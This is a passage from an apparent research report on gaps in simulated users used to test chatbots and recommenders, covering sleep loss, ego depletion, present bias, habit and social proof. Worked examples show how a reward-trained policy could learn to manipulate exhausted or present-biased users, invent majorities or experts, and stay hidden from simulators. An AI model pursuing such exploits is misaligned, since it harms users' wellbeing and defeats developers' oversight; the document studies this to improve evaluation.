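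People's own accounts come closer to that comparison. In *Sleep Disturbances, Psychosis Symptoms, and Suicidal Ideation in First Episode Psychosis*, participants described more suicidal thoughts and self-injury when they were awake at night. But these participants were already ill, and they were recalling distress rather than openness to influence. Tubbs and colleagues say that every part of their hypothesis still needs testing.

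### Self-control as a limited resource

Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term "ego depletion" in 1998 for the idea that using self-control leaves less of it for later. In the usual experiment, one group starts with a task that demands self-control and a comparison group starts with an easier version. Both groups then do a second task that also needs self-control. If the first group does worse on the second task, the researchers conclude that the first task used up some of that group's self-control.

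The early evidence for depletion looked strong. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes a meta-analysis of 198 tests from 83 studies, which found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect that large, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than one from the comparison group about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if depletion had no effect.

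That average was probably much too high, because small studies are more likely to be published when their results are positive. *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016), by two of the researchers behind the original meta-analysis, reports that another team corrected for this bias and got an effect close to zero. A further meta-analysis, which included unpublished studies, found a reliable effect only on standardised test scores.

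Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, which did not find the ego-depletion effect. Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016) also found none in *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*, although they had chosen a widely used task to maximize their chance of detecting the effect.

Critics of the 23-laboratory replication argue that its first task was too easy to deplete anyone. In the original version, people got used to crossing out every letter "e" in a text and then had to break the habit by following complicated new rules. The text was also hard to read. Dang (2016) objects in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* that the replication kept the complicated rules but left out the habit and the poor legibility. Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue in *Again,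 No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that a second multi-laboratory project does not settle whether ego depletion exists.

The critics are right that an experiment cannot refute depletion if it fails to deplete people, but their objection does not make the earlier studies more reliable. The average effect in those studies largely disappeared after correction for bias. A designer therefore has little reason to give a simulated user a store of willpower that shrinks with each refusal. Repeated requests may still wear people down, because every refusal takes time. The case against ego depletion also does not weaken the separate evidence on lost sleep.

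### Chatbot use at night

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour, and people wanted advice as well as information. The trade publication Search Engine Journal reports that on desktop computers "Work and Career" was the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., while "Religion and Philosophy" rose in the rankings from late night until dawn.

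A topic can rise in the rankings because more people ask about it or because fewer ask about other things, such as spreadsheets. The analysis also covered only consumer accounts. Still, it suggests that personal questions make up a larger share of what people ask a chatbot at night, when they may be short of sleep.

People can talk to companion chatbots for much longer than to general ones. The Character.AI users who shared their chats with Zhang and colleagues averaged about 100 messages per session. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analysed WildChat conversations and found that even the topics with the longest conversations averaged only 3.13 turns. A session of 100 messages could easily run past bedtime, though message counts cannot show whether anyone lost sleep.

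None of these studies measured whether a chatbot influences people more easily at night or after too little sleep. The evidence that tired users are easier to manipulate is therefore indirect and concerns judgement, mood and risk.

An experiment could directly test whether manipulation works better at night by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot in the afternoon or at 2 a.m., and to get either an honest or a manipulative version of the same harmless request. If manipulation raised acceptance from 40 to 50 per cent by day and from 40 to 60 per cent at night, the experiment would need about 3,000 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference between day and night. Some of the night group would have to sleep beforehand to separate the effect of the hour from the effect of lost sleep.

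Comparing ordinary chat logs by hour would take less work but could mislead, because different people write at different times. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020) found that suicidal thoughts came up in 28 per cent of a text-message counselling service's conversations at the morning peak and 22 per cent in the afternoon. The service assigned conversations to counsellors at random within each shift, so researchers could compare counsellors who had similar clients. A chatbot developer could likewise randomise harmless variations in wording within each hour and check whether their effects differ at night.

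### Adding a clock to a simulated user

Simulated users usually don't get tired as the night goes on, and they have no work the next morning to lose sleep before. They can read turn 200 as carefully as turn 2. A language model's behaviour may drift as a conversation grows, but the drift depends on the amount of text, not on hours spent awake.

A designer could add a fatigue level, F, from 0 for rested to 1 for exhausted. It would depend on the local time, hours awake and the previous night's sleep. With invented numbers, the chance that the user accepts an offer could be

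P = 0.30 − 0.10F + m(0.05 + 0.15F)

where m is 1 if the offer is manipulative and 0 if it is honest.

| User | Accepts honest offer | Accepts manipulative offer | Gain from manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested (F = 0) | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Exhausted (F = 1) | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

Suppose each sale earns a reward of 1, and complaints reduce the reward by an average of 0.10 per manipulative offer. On average, manipulating a rested user then lowers the reward by 0.05, while manipulating an exhausted one raises it by 0.10. Training would favour a policy that manipulates only exhausted users, if the policy can identify them. The time of each message is an obvious cue, and a developer may supply it for innocent reasons, such as setting reminders.

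The policy would look honest with a simulated user whose F is always 0. It would also look honest if the designer included only the −0.10F term, because tired users would accept fewer offers of any kind and manipulation would still gain only 5 points.

Each part of the formula would come from different data. Time-use surveys show how many people are awake at each hour, and volunteers' sleep diaries could show how rested chatbot users are. The 0.15 has to come from an experiment like the one described above. Until someone runs it, a tester can try a range of values. In this example, manipulating exhausted users becomes profitable once the value exceeds 0.05, and knowing that threshold is more useful than a single guess.

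The effects of lost sleep should also carry over to the next day. If a chatbot keeps someone talking until 3 a.m., she may be more tired and easier to influence the following evening, so a policy rewarded for time spent could gain reward from both conversations. A simulator that resets the user after each conversation would miss the effect on the second.

### Reminders to take a break

Some governments already require chatbot companies to interrupt long sessions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) introduced reminders for minors who use companion chatbots. In September 2026 the state replaced that duty with stricter limits (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Latham & Watkins's *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026.

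| Rule | Users covered | Time limit | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours | Remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
| California, SB 1119 | Children, or everyone if the company does not determine users' ages | One hour per session and two hours per day | Limit use by default, with changes only by a parent, and give usage reminders |
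| China, Article 18 | Users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Every two consecutive hours | Remind them how long they have been using the service |

The entry for China follows Latham & Watkins' reading. The December 2025 draft seemed broader. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it would require companies to ask users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and the report did not mention signs of dependence.

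California may also have left a six-month gap in which neither its old law nor its new one requires companies to remind minors to take a break. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements apply only from 1 July. The old reminder duty appears to end in January.

All of these rules are based on hours of use, regardless of the time of day. An adult who opens a companion app at 2 a.m. and closes it at 3:50 would get no reminder under SB 243 or the Chinese rule. Even the one-hour limit in SB 1119 would let a child start at 2 a.m. and continue until 3.

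The laws also address what a chatbot does when someone tries to stop using it. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to ensure that chatbots don't discourage children from taking breaks, and China's rules forbid companies from obstructing a user who asks to leave. These requirements target the goodbye tactics described earlier and could help at any hour.

A company can display reminders that don't work. SB 1119 requires companies to check that children and parents can find and use the safety features, but a child can notice a reminder and keep talking. The law's independent audits must also document how companies tested the effectiveness of their protections, though the first audits are not due until 2029. A company could find out sooner whether reminders work by randomly varying when they appear and measuring whether people stop, how soon they return and how much they sleep. Simulated users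 could not replace people in that experiment, because a model does not get tired and would stop or continue according to its prompt.

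## Habit and self-control problems in models of rational choice

Someone can open a video app at eight in the evening, planning to watch for ten minutes, and still be watching at nine, even though she isn't tired and nobody has lied to her. Economists explain this with present bias and with habit, which grows stronger with each session. Both are so common that a recommendation policy can exploit them without learning anything about the user. The simulated users in recommender research usually lack present bias because their designers assume that users want whatever they choose.

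### Choices as preferences

Many simulators of recommender systems give each item a utility, a number for how much the user likes it. They then use the multinomial logit formula to turn utilities into choices. If the system shows k items, the chance that the user picks item i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / [exp(u₀) + exp(u₁) + … + exp(uₖ)]

where uᵢ is the utility of item i and u₀ is the utility of picking nothing. If picking nothing has a utility of 0 and the only item has a utility of 1, the user picks the item 73 per cent of the time. At a utility of 2, she picks it 88 per cent of the time. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) describes this as a standard model that researchers use extensively.

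*A Load Balanced Recommendation Approach* (2021) used RecSim, the forerunner of Google's RecSim NG, to simulate readers whose utility for a document is a weighted average of its general quality and their interest in its topic. The recommender earns a fixed reward of 4 whenever the reader selects a document, whether or not the reader is later glad they did.

Some simulated users have tastes that drift. In one example that Mladenov and colleagues built with RecSim NG, the user discovers an item's quality only by consuming it, and her interests then move towards the item if it was good and away from it if it was bad. Other simulated users get bored. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) treats a user's interest like a natural resource, which constant recommendations can exhaust and breaks can restore. But a user who drifts or gets bored still does what she wants at each moment, so modelling drift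 or boredom doesn't capture the failure to keep a plan.

Leaving out self-control is reasonable when a test only measures whether a recommender can find films that people like. Mladenov and Hsu (2019) say that *RecSim* is not meant to simulate all user behaviour in detail, because researchers need to isolate the behaviour they are studying.

### Present bias

The usual formula for present bias is the beta-delta model, which the economist David Laibson applied to self-control in 1997. A person deciding today values a course of action at

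U = b₀ + β(δb₁ + δ²b₂ + δ³b₃ + …)

where b₀ is today's benefit, b₁ is tomorrow's, and so on, with costs as negative benefits. The ordinary discount factor, δ, is very close to 1 for a single day. The extra factor β shrinks everything that isn't happening now. A consistent person has a β of 1, and a present-biased person has a lower one.

Suppose one more session on an app is worth 1 now and does 1.2 worth of harm tomorrow, in lost sleep or unfinished work, and δ is 1. A consistent user stops, because 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, but a user with a β of 0.7 continues, because 1 − 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.16. A simulator that treats choices as preferences would count the extra session as a benefit to the second user.

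Her own plans show why that is wrong. The day before, both the session and its downside were still in the future, so she would have valued the session at 0.7 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.14 and planned to stop. A user who is simply impatient, with a β of 1 and a δ of 0.7, also values the session at 0.16 when it is in front of him, but the day before he would have valued it at 0.7 − 0.49 × 1.2 = 0.11 and planned to continue. Both users click in the same way, so only their plans reveal which of them has a self-control problem.

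Fitting the simulator to more data doesn't solve this. In the logit formula, if leaving has a utility of 0, the present-biased user continues 54 per cent of the time. A designer who fitted the formula to thousands of her choices would accurately estimate the utility of continuing as 0.16, but by her own earlier judgement it should be negative.

### A habit that grows with use

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, represent habit as a stock of past use:

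sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here xₜ is the amount of use in period t, sₜ is the habit stock at the start of that period, and ρ (0 ≤ ρ < 1) is the share of that stock that carries over to the next period. A larger stock increases the desire to use again.

A habit can lead someone with only mild present bias to continue when she would otherwise stop. Suppose her β is 0.9, so she values the session at 1 − 0.9 × 1.2 = −0.08 and stops. Suppose also that half the habit stock carries over each day and that each unit of it adds 0.1 to a session's immediate value. If a promotion gets her to use the app three days in a row, her habit stock reaches 0.875. On the fourth day the session is worth 1.0875 − 1.08 = 0.0075, so she continues without the promotion. This example assumes she ignores the effect of today's session on tomorrow's habit, and the experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that people mostly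 ignore this effect.

### The Digital Addiction experiment

The experiment ran from March to July 2020 with about 2,000 American adults who used Android phones. An app recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these combined. The researchers randomised two treatments independently, one to measure habit and one to measure self-control.

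To measure habit, they paid a quarter of the participants to use the six apps less for three weeks, at $2.50 per hour. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments ended, it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Without habit, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

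To measure self-control, the researchers let 60 per cent of the participants set daily time limits for their own apps. Changes took effect the next day, so people could not simply raise a limit in the moment, though many could postpone a limit after a short delay. Setting limits was voluntary and unpaid. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and 78 per cent of the group still had limits tight enough to matter in the final weeks. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone.

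Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate how much people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems. Their model adds a temptation term to the value of using an app now, instead of using β, but they say it makes similar predictions to a model with β. Removing temptation would directly reduce use by about 24 minutes a day. Lower use would also weaken the habit, bringing the total reduction to 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of the time people spent on these apps.

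The 31 per cent is less certain than the direct results. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, when people had more free time. Under the model, the effect of the limits should also grow as habits fade, but it shrank slightly. However, most of the researchers' alternative assumptions gave a larger share.

Commitment devices are not always this popular. In *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, Acland and Chow (2025) offered players of an online game ways to limit their own play, and about 25 per cent used them. Allcott and colleagues had guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and expect that merely offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

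### Engagement as a misleading signal

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a company can be wrong to assume that people stay longer on a better product, even if it only wants to make its users happy.

In their model, the user has two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. "System 2" looks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as the person's real ones. After each item, system 1 keeps the user in the app with probability p, whatever system 2 wants. Otherwise system 2 decides. System 2 still wants more after an item with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. System 2 also decides whether to open the app.

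Under these rules, the average session has 1/(1 − q) items that the user values and p/(1 − p) items that she watches only on impulse. In the following example, with invented numbers, each valued item is worth 1.5, and the time each item takes would be worth 1 elsewhere.

| Version of the app | p | Valued items | Items on impulse | Session length | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
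| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Better content | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Both new versions lengthen the session by 40 per cent. An A/B test of session length would show no difference between them, although one makes the user better off and the other removes most of the app's value to her.

If the company keeps making the app harder to put down, engagement rises and then collapses. Once p passes about 0.83, the user expects to lose more from the impulsive items than she gains from the others, so she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to quitting an addictive substance "cold turkey", and note that the people who delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users. A simulated user without system 1 would never quit this way, so it would give the developer no warning.

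Better content also lengthens sessions, so the model doesn't imply that all engagement is bad. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of additional data can help a platform tell whether long sessions come from better content or from self-control problems. A platform could, for example, ask some users the next morning whether the previous night's session was worth their time.

### Habitual use of chatbots

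There is less evidence about chatbots than about social media. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults named habitual use, efficiency and delegating tasks as factors that lead to dependence on AI. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) includes paraphrased Reddit posts from people who had tried to stop. One user of Character.AI often promised to stop for the night and then found that hours had passed. Another had wanted to quit long before doing so and sometimes stayed up until the early morning despite having work. These accounts match present bias closely, but people who post about addiction are not typical users.

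Researchers can learn more about a habit by having people stop. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, a mix of workers and students, to stop using language models for four working days and keep a diary. The participants found this uncomfortable. Some put tasks off until the study ended, and one would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment due. But they also felt that the work they did without the models was more their own.

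Such discomfort doesn't establish a self-control problem. One participant compared it to living without a dishwasher, and few people who miss a dishwasher wish they used it less. The study also included only people who scored high on a dependence questionnaire, and it had no comparison group.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran a much larger experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 addresses. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also saw more people in person. Some participants said they had asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

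If chatbot use is habit-forming, the 14-day group should have kept using it less after the experiment ended, as the paid group did in the Digital Addiction experiment. Two weeks after the end, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group (by 0.43 standard deviations). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. People may have overestimated how much they had changed, or the smaller sample may have been too noisy to show a real difference. Dropout adds to the uncertainty, since about 26 per cent of the one-day group left before the end of the main experiment, compared with 14 per cent of the 14-day group.

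The experiment also could not measure self-control, because the researchers chose how long people had to abstain. A direct test would copy the other half of the Digital Addiction design and let 50% of users, chosen at random, limit their own chatbot use. If few set limits, or if the limits hardly changed their use, heavy chatbot use would look more like ordinary demand for a useful tool.

### Rational addiction and paternalism

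Some economists would reject the idea that a strong habit is a weakness. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction, a person knows that using something today will make her want it more tomorrow, and takes this into account. Practising the guitar every day forms a habit too. If people choose their habits with this foresight, their choices show what they want, and the usual simulator correctly treats those choices as preferences.

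This theory makes two predictions that the Digital Addiction experiment could test. The researchers announced the payments three weeks in advance. A rational user would have cut down early, because a weaker habit would make the paid weeks easier. The model predicted an early cut of about 16 minutes a day, but people cut only about 2 minutes in the second half of the waiting period. Their forecasts of their own later use were about right, so they understood habit but didn't act on that understanding.

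A rational user would also pay nothing to restrict her own future choices, but participants gave up an average of $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limits. Other research has found people sometimes take up commitment devices like these limits by mistake or to please the experimenter. Allcott and colleagues think that explanation is less likely here, because participants kept their limits in place for 12 weeks.

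These results count strongly against the purest form of the theory, but not against all of it. Allcott and colleagues stress that habit formation alone is not irrational and may reflect learning or friendships that people maintain online. A simulated user with a habit stock but no present bias therefore does not have a self-control problem.

The charge of paternalism is harder to answer with data. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the right ones. But someone who decides at noon to be in bed by ten may be too strict with herself, and the videos she is laughing at by eleven may be the best part of her day. Even the losses that Allcott and colleagues calculate are modest, at about 22 cents per person per day, and they vary widely. The researchers estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 26 per cent of people and more than 100 minutes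 for 13 per cent, so a limit strict enough to help the second group would mostly be a nuisance to the first.

The objection is strongest against rules that set the same limit for every adult. It is weaker against a test that compares what people do with what they planned, because the developer doesn't have to decide how much use is too much. Such a test still gives the earlier plan some authority over the later choice. But if a new policy widens the gap between what people planned and what they do, and they still wish the next day that they had stopped, it is hard to argue that the policy only gave them what they wanted.

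### An exploit that needs no cue

Suppose a policy is rewarded when the user continues, and it can offer her one of two things at the end of a session. A short lesson is worth nothing now and 0.1 tomorrow. A gripping video is the session from the earlier example, worth 1 now and −1.2 tomorrow. The logit formula gives these chances that she continues:

| Offer | Consistent user | Present-biased user (β = 0.7) |
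|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 52% | 52% |
| Gripping video | 45% | 54% |

A policy trained with consistent simulated users offers lessons, while one trained with present-biased people offers the video. The policy doesn't have to identify which users are present-biased, as long as more than about 77 per cent of them are. In the Digital Addiction experiment, about 89 per cent of the people who could set limits set one tight enough to restrict them at some point. This doesn't measure β, but it suggests that some degree of self-control problem is close to universal. A policy that also has data on how long each person usually stays could save its most gripping material for those who find it hardest to leave.

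Recommending a gripping video becomes manipulative when the policy selects the video because people give in to it against their own plans. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* warns that a system built to schedule healthy breaks could use the same control over timing to foster addictive habits.

The first of the three conditions for a dangerous omission holds for any reward based on sessions, clicks or time, and the second holds because the exploit works on nearly everyone. Whether the third holds depends on how the designer built the simulated user. If she acts on her considered preferences, she turns the video down and the exploit stays hidden. If she was fitted to real clicks, she accepts the video as often as people do, so the behaviour is visible. But it is recorded as satisfaction, so a developer who checks whether the simulated users are better off will find that they are.

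This weakness is also easier to test for than a rare one, because a handful of present-biased simulated users would be enough to expose a policy that exploits nearly everyone. Each would need to output both the choice she makes now and the choice she would have made for herself the day before.

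## Social proof: the missing influence of other people

Someone choosing travel insurance may pick the more expensive policy because a chatbot tells her that most travellers do. This is an example of social proof, the tendency to treat other people's choices as a guide to one's own. A system can exploit it by inventing a majority, writing fake reviews or presenting several AI agents that all give the same advice.

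### Two reasons to follow a majority

A majority's view is evidence, because many people are less likely to be wrong than one. Psychologists call the effect of this evidence informational influence. Disagreeing can also lead to embarrassment or rejection, so someone may go along with a group she thinks is wrong, which is called normative influence. According to *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026), normative influence on people is stronger when others can see their choice, will judge them for it or will keep working with them.

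A calculation shows how informational influence becomes a vulnerability. Suppose two insurers are equally likely to be the better one, and each customer independently picks the better one 60 per cent of the time. Each customer's choice multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen insurer by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If five customers all chose the same insurer, the odds that it is the better one are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1 (88 per cent), so following them is sensible.

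If a chatbot invented the five customers, the probability is still 50 per cent. If the advice comes from five AI agents that run on the same model and always agree, they count as one adviser, and the probability is 60 per cent. In either case, the user is wrong to respond as though five independent people had agreed.

### Experiments with people

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a reference line. Each participant sat with a group of confederates, who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the participant spoke. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's participants gave wrong answers in 36.8 per cent of these trials, while *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) puts the figure at about 32 per cent. The error rate fell to about 5.5 per cent when one confederate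 gave the correct answer.

Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33 per cent. When they paid participants for correct answers, the rate fell to 25 per cent. Payment gives people who know the right answer a reason to say it even if they will stand out, so the drop suggests that some had conformed against their own judgement. Payment may also have made people look harder at the lines.

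Payment can instead increase conformity when people are unsure. Franzen and Mader describe a small experiment on eyewitness identification in which payment roughly halved conformity on easy tasks but increased it on difficult ones. In another experiment, 391 people answered trivia questions online while seeing the most popular answer, and payment made them more likely to match it. People who want to be right have good reason to rely on others when they don't know the answer.

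The size of the effect depends on the setting. Conformity averaged 25 per cent across 44 close replications of Asch's experiment, and *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* reports mixed results for tasks more ambiguous than comparing lines. Franzen and Mader also found 38 per cent conformity on political opinions. In an earlier study of 58 people, 8 per cent changed their minds on a local political issue after reading information that contradicted their view, and 38 per cent did so after a face-to-face group discussion. The discussion also exposed people to arguments for up to 45 minutes, so the gap does not measure social pressure alone.

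Other people's choices influence online shoppers, even though shoppers rarely have to defend a choice in front of a group. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), 14,341 participants listened to unknown songs from a list of 48 and could download the ones they liked. Some chose independently, while the rest were split among eight separate "worlds" and could see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

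In all eight worlds, downloads were spread less evenly across songs than among people who chose independently. The same song could succeed in one world and fail in another, although the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed songs in order of popularity, perhaps partly because people look first at the top of a list.

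False popularity counts can also influence people's choices. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers inverted the displayed popularity of songs in an online music market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A developer who looked only at the later downloads could conclude that the false counts had been accurate.

### A user with nobody else to listen to

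Simulated users usually interact with the system alone. The customer in τ-bench has a goal and perhaps a mood, but no friends to consult and no other customers to copy. In a choice model with a fixed utility for each item, a download count has no effect unless the designer adds it to the formula. A language model playing a persona can respond to the claim that "most people agree", but how it responds depends on the model.

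Leaving out friends can also make a simulator overstate harm, as in the earlier example of quitting a job. Asch's result with a single ally suggests that even one dissenting friend could strongly protect a user against an invented majority.

Asch's participants faced other people, so his results may not apply to a product in which several AI agents talk to one person. Someone may not care whether a group of agents approves of her. But many people answered politely when a companion chatbot tried to stop them leaving, so disagreeing with agents may be socially uncomfortable. It would probably be more uncomfortable if the agents passed for people, as the romance-baiting agent did. An experiment could give participants the same bad advice from one agent or five, and tell half of those with five that all the agents run on the same model. If the extra agents were just as persuasive to the participants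 who were told this, those participants would be treating one model's opinion as five independent ones.

### Conformity in language models

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave three language models a written version of Asch's task in which five scripted participants answered first. The prompt described an ordinary group task in some runs and named the Asch conformity experiment in others. Bose also tried a warm, cooperative persona that valued group harmony, and a version of the task that replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols.

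| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, experiment not named | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lines, experiment named | 0% | 0.4% | 83.3% |
| Lines, experiment named, agreeable persona | 10.0% | 46.2% | 96.7% |
| Invented symbols, experiment named, agreeable persona | 2.2% | 3.8% | 85.8% |

Without the experiment's name or the persona, none of the models followed the group. Adding the name changed only gpt-oss-120B's behavior: it sometimes stated the correct answer and then overrode it to agree with the others. It may have been acting out a result it knew from its training data, or treating the word "conformity" in the name as an instruction. Giving the task a wrong label and seeing whether the model follows it could help separate these explanations, but Bose has not yet run that test.

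Soffer and colleagues found more conformity when they tested 12 models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on nine tasks that included line comparisons, school science and logic puzzles. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly on its own, then showed it the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time, or 6.7 per cent when asked to reason first. These rates are only loosely comparable with Asch's 32 per cent, because the answers to his line questions were obvious, whereas a model can get a science question right without being sure of the answer. The prompts also told the models that they were taking part in a study.

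A correct ally did not help these models resist a wrong majority as it helps people. When the majority and the ally belonged to the same group as the model, conformity was 16.4 per cent with the ally and 16.7 per cent without. If a developer adds a dissenting agent to protect users from a unanimous group of agents, a test with simulated users might show no benefit even if the dissenter would protect real people.

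### Social pressure without a social price

Bito and colleagues looked for normative influence by asking six models to vote on whether to display an apple or a banana. The prompt gave each model a private preference and told it that other people preferred the other fruit. Neither fruit was correct, so the researchers could change the social setting without changing the evidence.

Four of the six models followed the others more often when the ballot showed their names than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot, but conformed more when told that the vote would count in a performance review or that the group would keep working together. Llama 3.1 8B did not react to any of these changes.

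The models clearly respond to descriptions of social pressure, but this is weak evidence that a simulated user would feel it as a person does. A sentence about a performance review is also a strong hint about what the researcher expects. There was no human comparison group, and a model has nothing at stake when it changes its vote. Llama 3.1 70B followed the others every time when the ballot was named, so as a simulated user it could greatly exaggerate the effect of a public vote.

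Language models can also misjudge whose opinion matters. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that nine experts, nine friends or nine other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. On a reading test, the models were wrong 10 to 12 per cent of the time when they saw no outside answers, 16.0 per cent when other language models had all given the wrong answer, and 36.5 per cent when experts had. Friends had roughly the same effect as other language models.

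The result resembles the earlier finding that models playing Reddit users gave too much weight to signs of credibility. If simulated users react this strongly to the word "expert", training with them will reward a policy more for inventing experts than for inventing friends. Bajaj and Tiganj did not test people, so their experiment cannot show whether invented experts or invented friends would persuade real users more.

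Models may also misjudge the strength of evidence. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models one private clue and the opinions of one to three advisers, and stated how reliable each was. A weight of 1 means a model uses evidence exactly as probability theory recommends. When each clue or adviser was right about two-thirds of the time or more, the models gave both too little weight. When each was right only 55 per cent of the time, the models gave the advisers a weight above 1.55 and their own clue a weight of 0.81. The paper compares this shift to normative influence, but it could equally be a mistake in handling weak evidence. The weakest evidence also appeared only in a legal scenario, so the setting may have contributed.

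Adding a persona does not reliably fix these problems. Bose also tested whether a model is more willing to grant a costly request after someone has done it a favour. With an agreeable persona, gpt-oss-120B granted every request, and with a sceptical persona it granted almost none, whether or not there had been a favour. Because the persona alone determined the answer, neither persona made the simulated person vulnerable to favours.

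### How famous experiments produce false validation

Asch's experiment may be a poor test of whether a simulated user follows crowds as people do. Its results are well known, so language models have probably been trained on descriptions of it.

If the developer tested only Asch's lines, she could wrongly conclude that a simulated user conforms as people do. When told the experiment's name and given the agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46.2 per cent of the time on the lines, not far above the human rate, but only 3.8 per cent of the time on invented symbols. The developer might approve this simulated user and use it to test a shopping assistant that makes up claims about what most people choose. The simulated shopper could ignore those claims, and the assistant would look harmless.

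This problem extends well beyond Asch. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports an audit of 576 studies that used groups of language models to simulate social behaviour. Six recent models read the studies' instructions and correctly identified what the researchers were testing in 65.2 per cent of cases. For studies of conformity and peer influence, the figure was about 84 per cent. An earlier review of 39 papers with older models found a rate of 50.8 per cent. This suggests the problem is growing as models improve, although the two reviews covered different papers.

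Some prompts also instruct the simulated people to produce the result under study. The six models rated 50.6 per cent of the instructions as steering the simulated people too much, though their agreement with human judges was only moderate. In one fake-news simulation, the original prompt told the simulated people to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. When the auditors removed that instruction, the share who believed the news fell from 56.1 to 32.8 per cent.

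The auditors also repeated a study of herd behaviour. In the original, models read in the prompt how many others had chosen each answer, while in the new version they learned this through a group discussion. Models changed their answers less often after the discussion, and in some set-ups the herd effect disappeared. Overall, the odds of changing an answer differed by a factor of 1.54 between the two versions.

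The auditors conclude that the study's design probably produced the original herd effect. That may be partly true, but a majority is also harder to identify in a discussion than in a list of numbers. People often see bare numbers too, as they did in the music market. The smaller effect is therefore a reason to distrust claims about group discussions, but it does not show that the original prompt modeled a shopping page badly.

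A developer can reduce the risk of a false match by leaving out the experiment's name, writing new content and removing any instruction to conform. The developer should then compare the results with human data, as a later section explains.

### When the omission hides manipulation

Exploiting social proof can raise any reward based on purchases, downloads or accepted advice. False claims about what most people think or do are less likely to raise a reward for independently checked accuracy, at least on questions with a right answer.

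The policy also doesn't need to identify particularly vulnerable users, because conformity is common. Targeting by personality might not help much. Franzen and Mader tested intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits, and only openness was convincingly related to conformity. Uncertainty may be a better cue, and users often reveal it by asking which option to choose.

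Whether the third condition is met depends on the simulator. A choice model that ignores popularity meets it completely. A language model may ignore a majority in one prompt and follow it every time in another, so a test could hide or exaggerate manipulation depending on how the prompt is worded.

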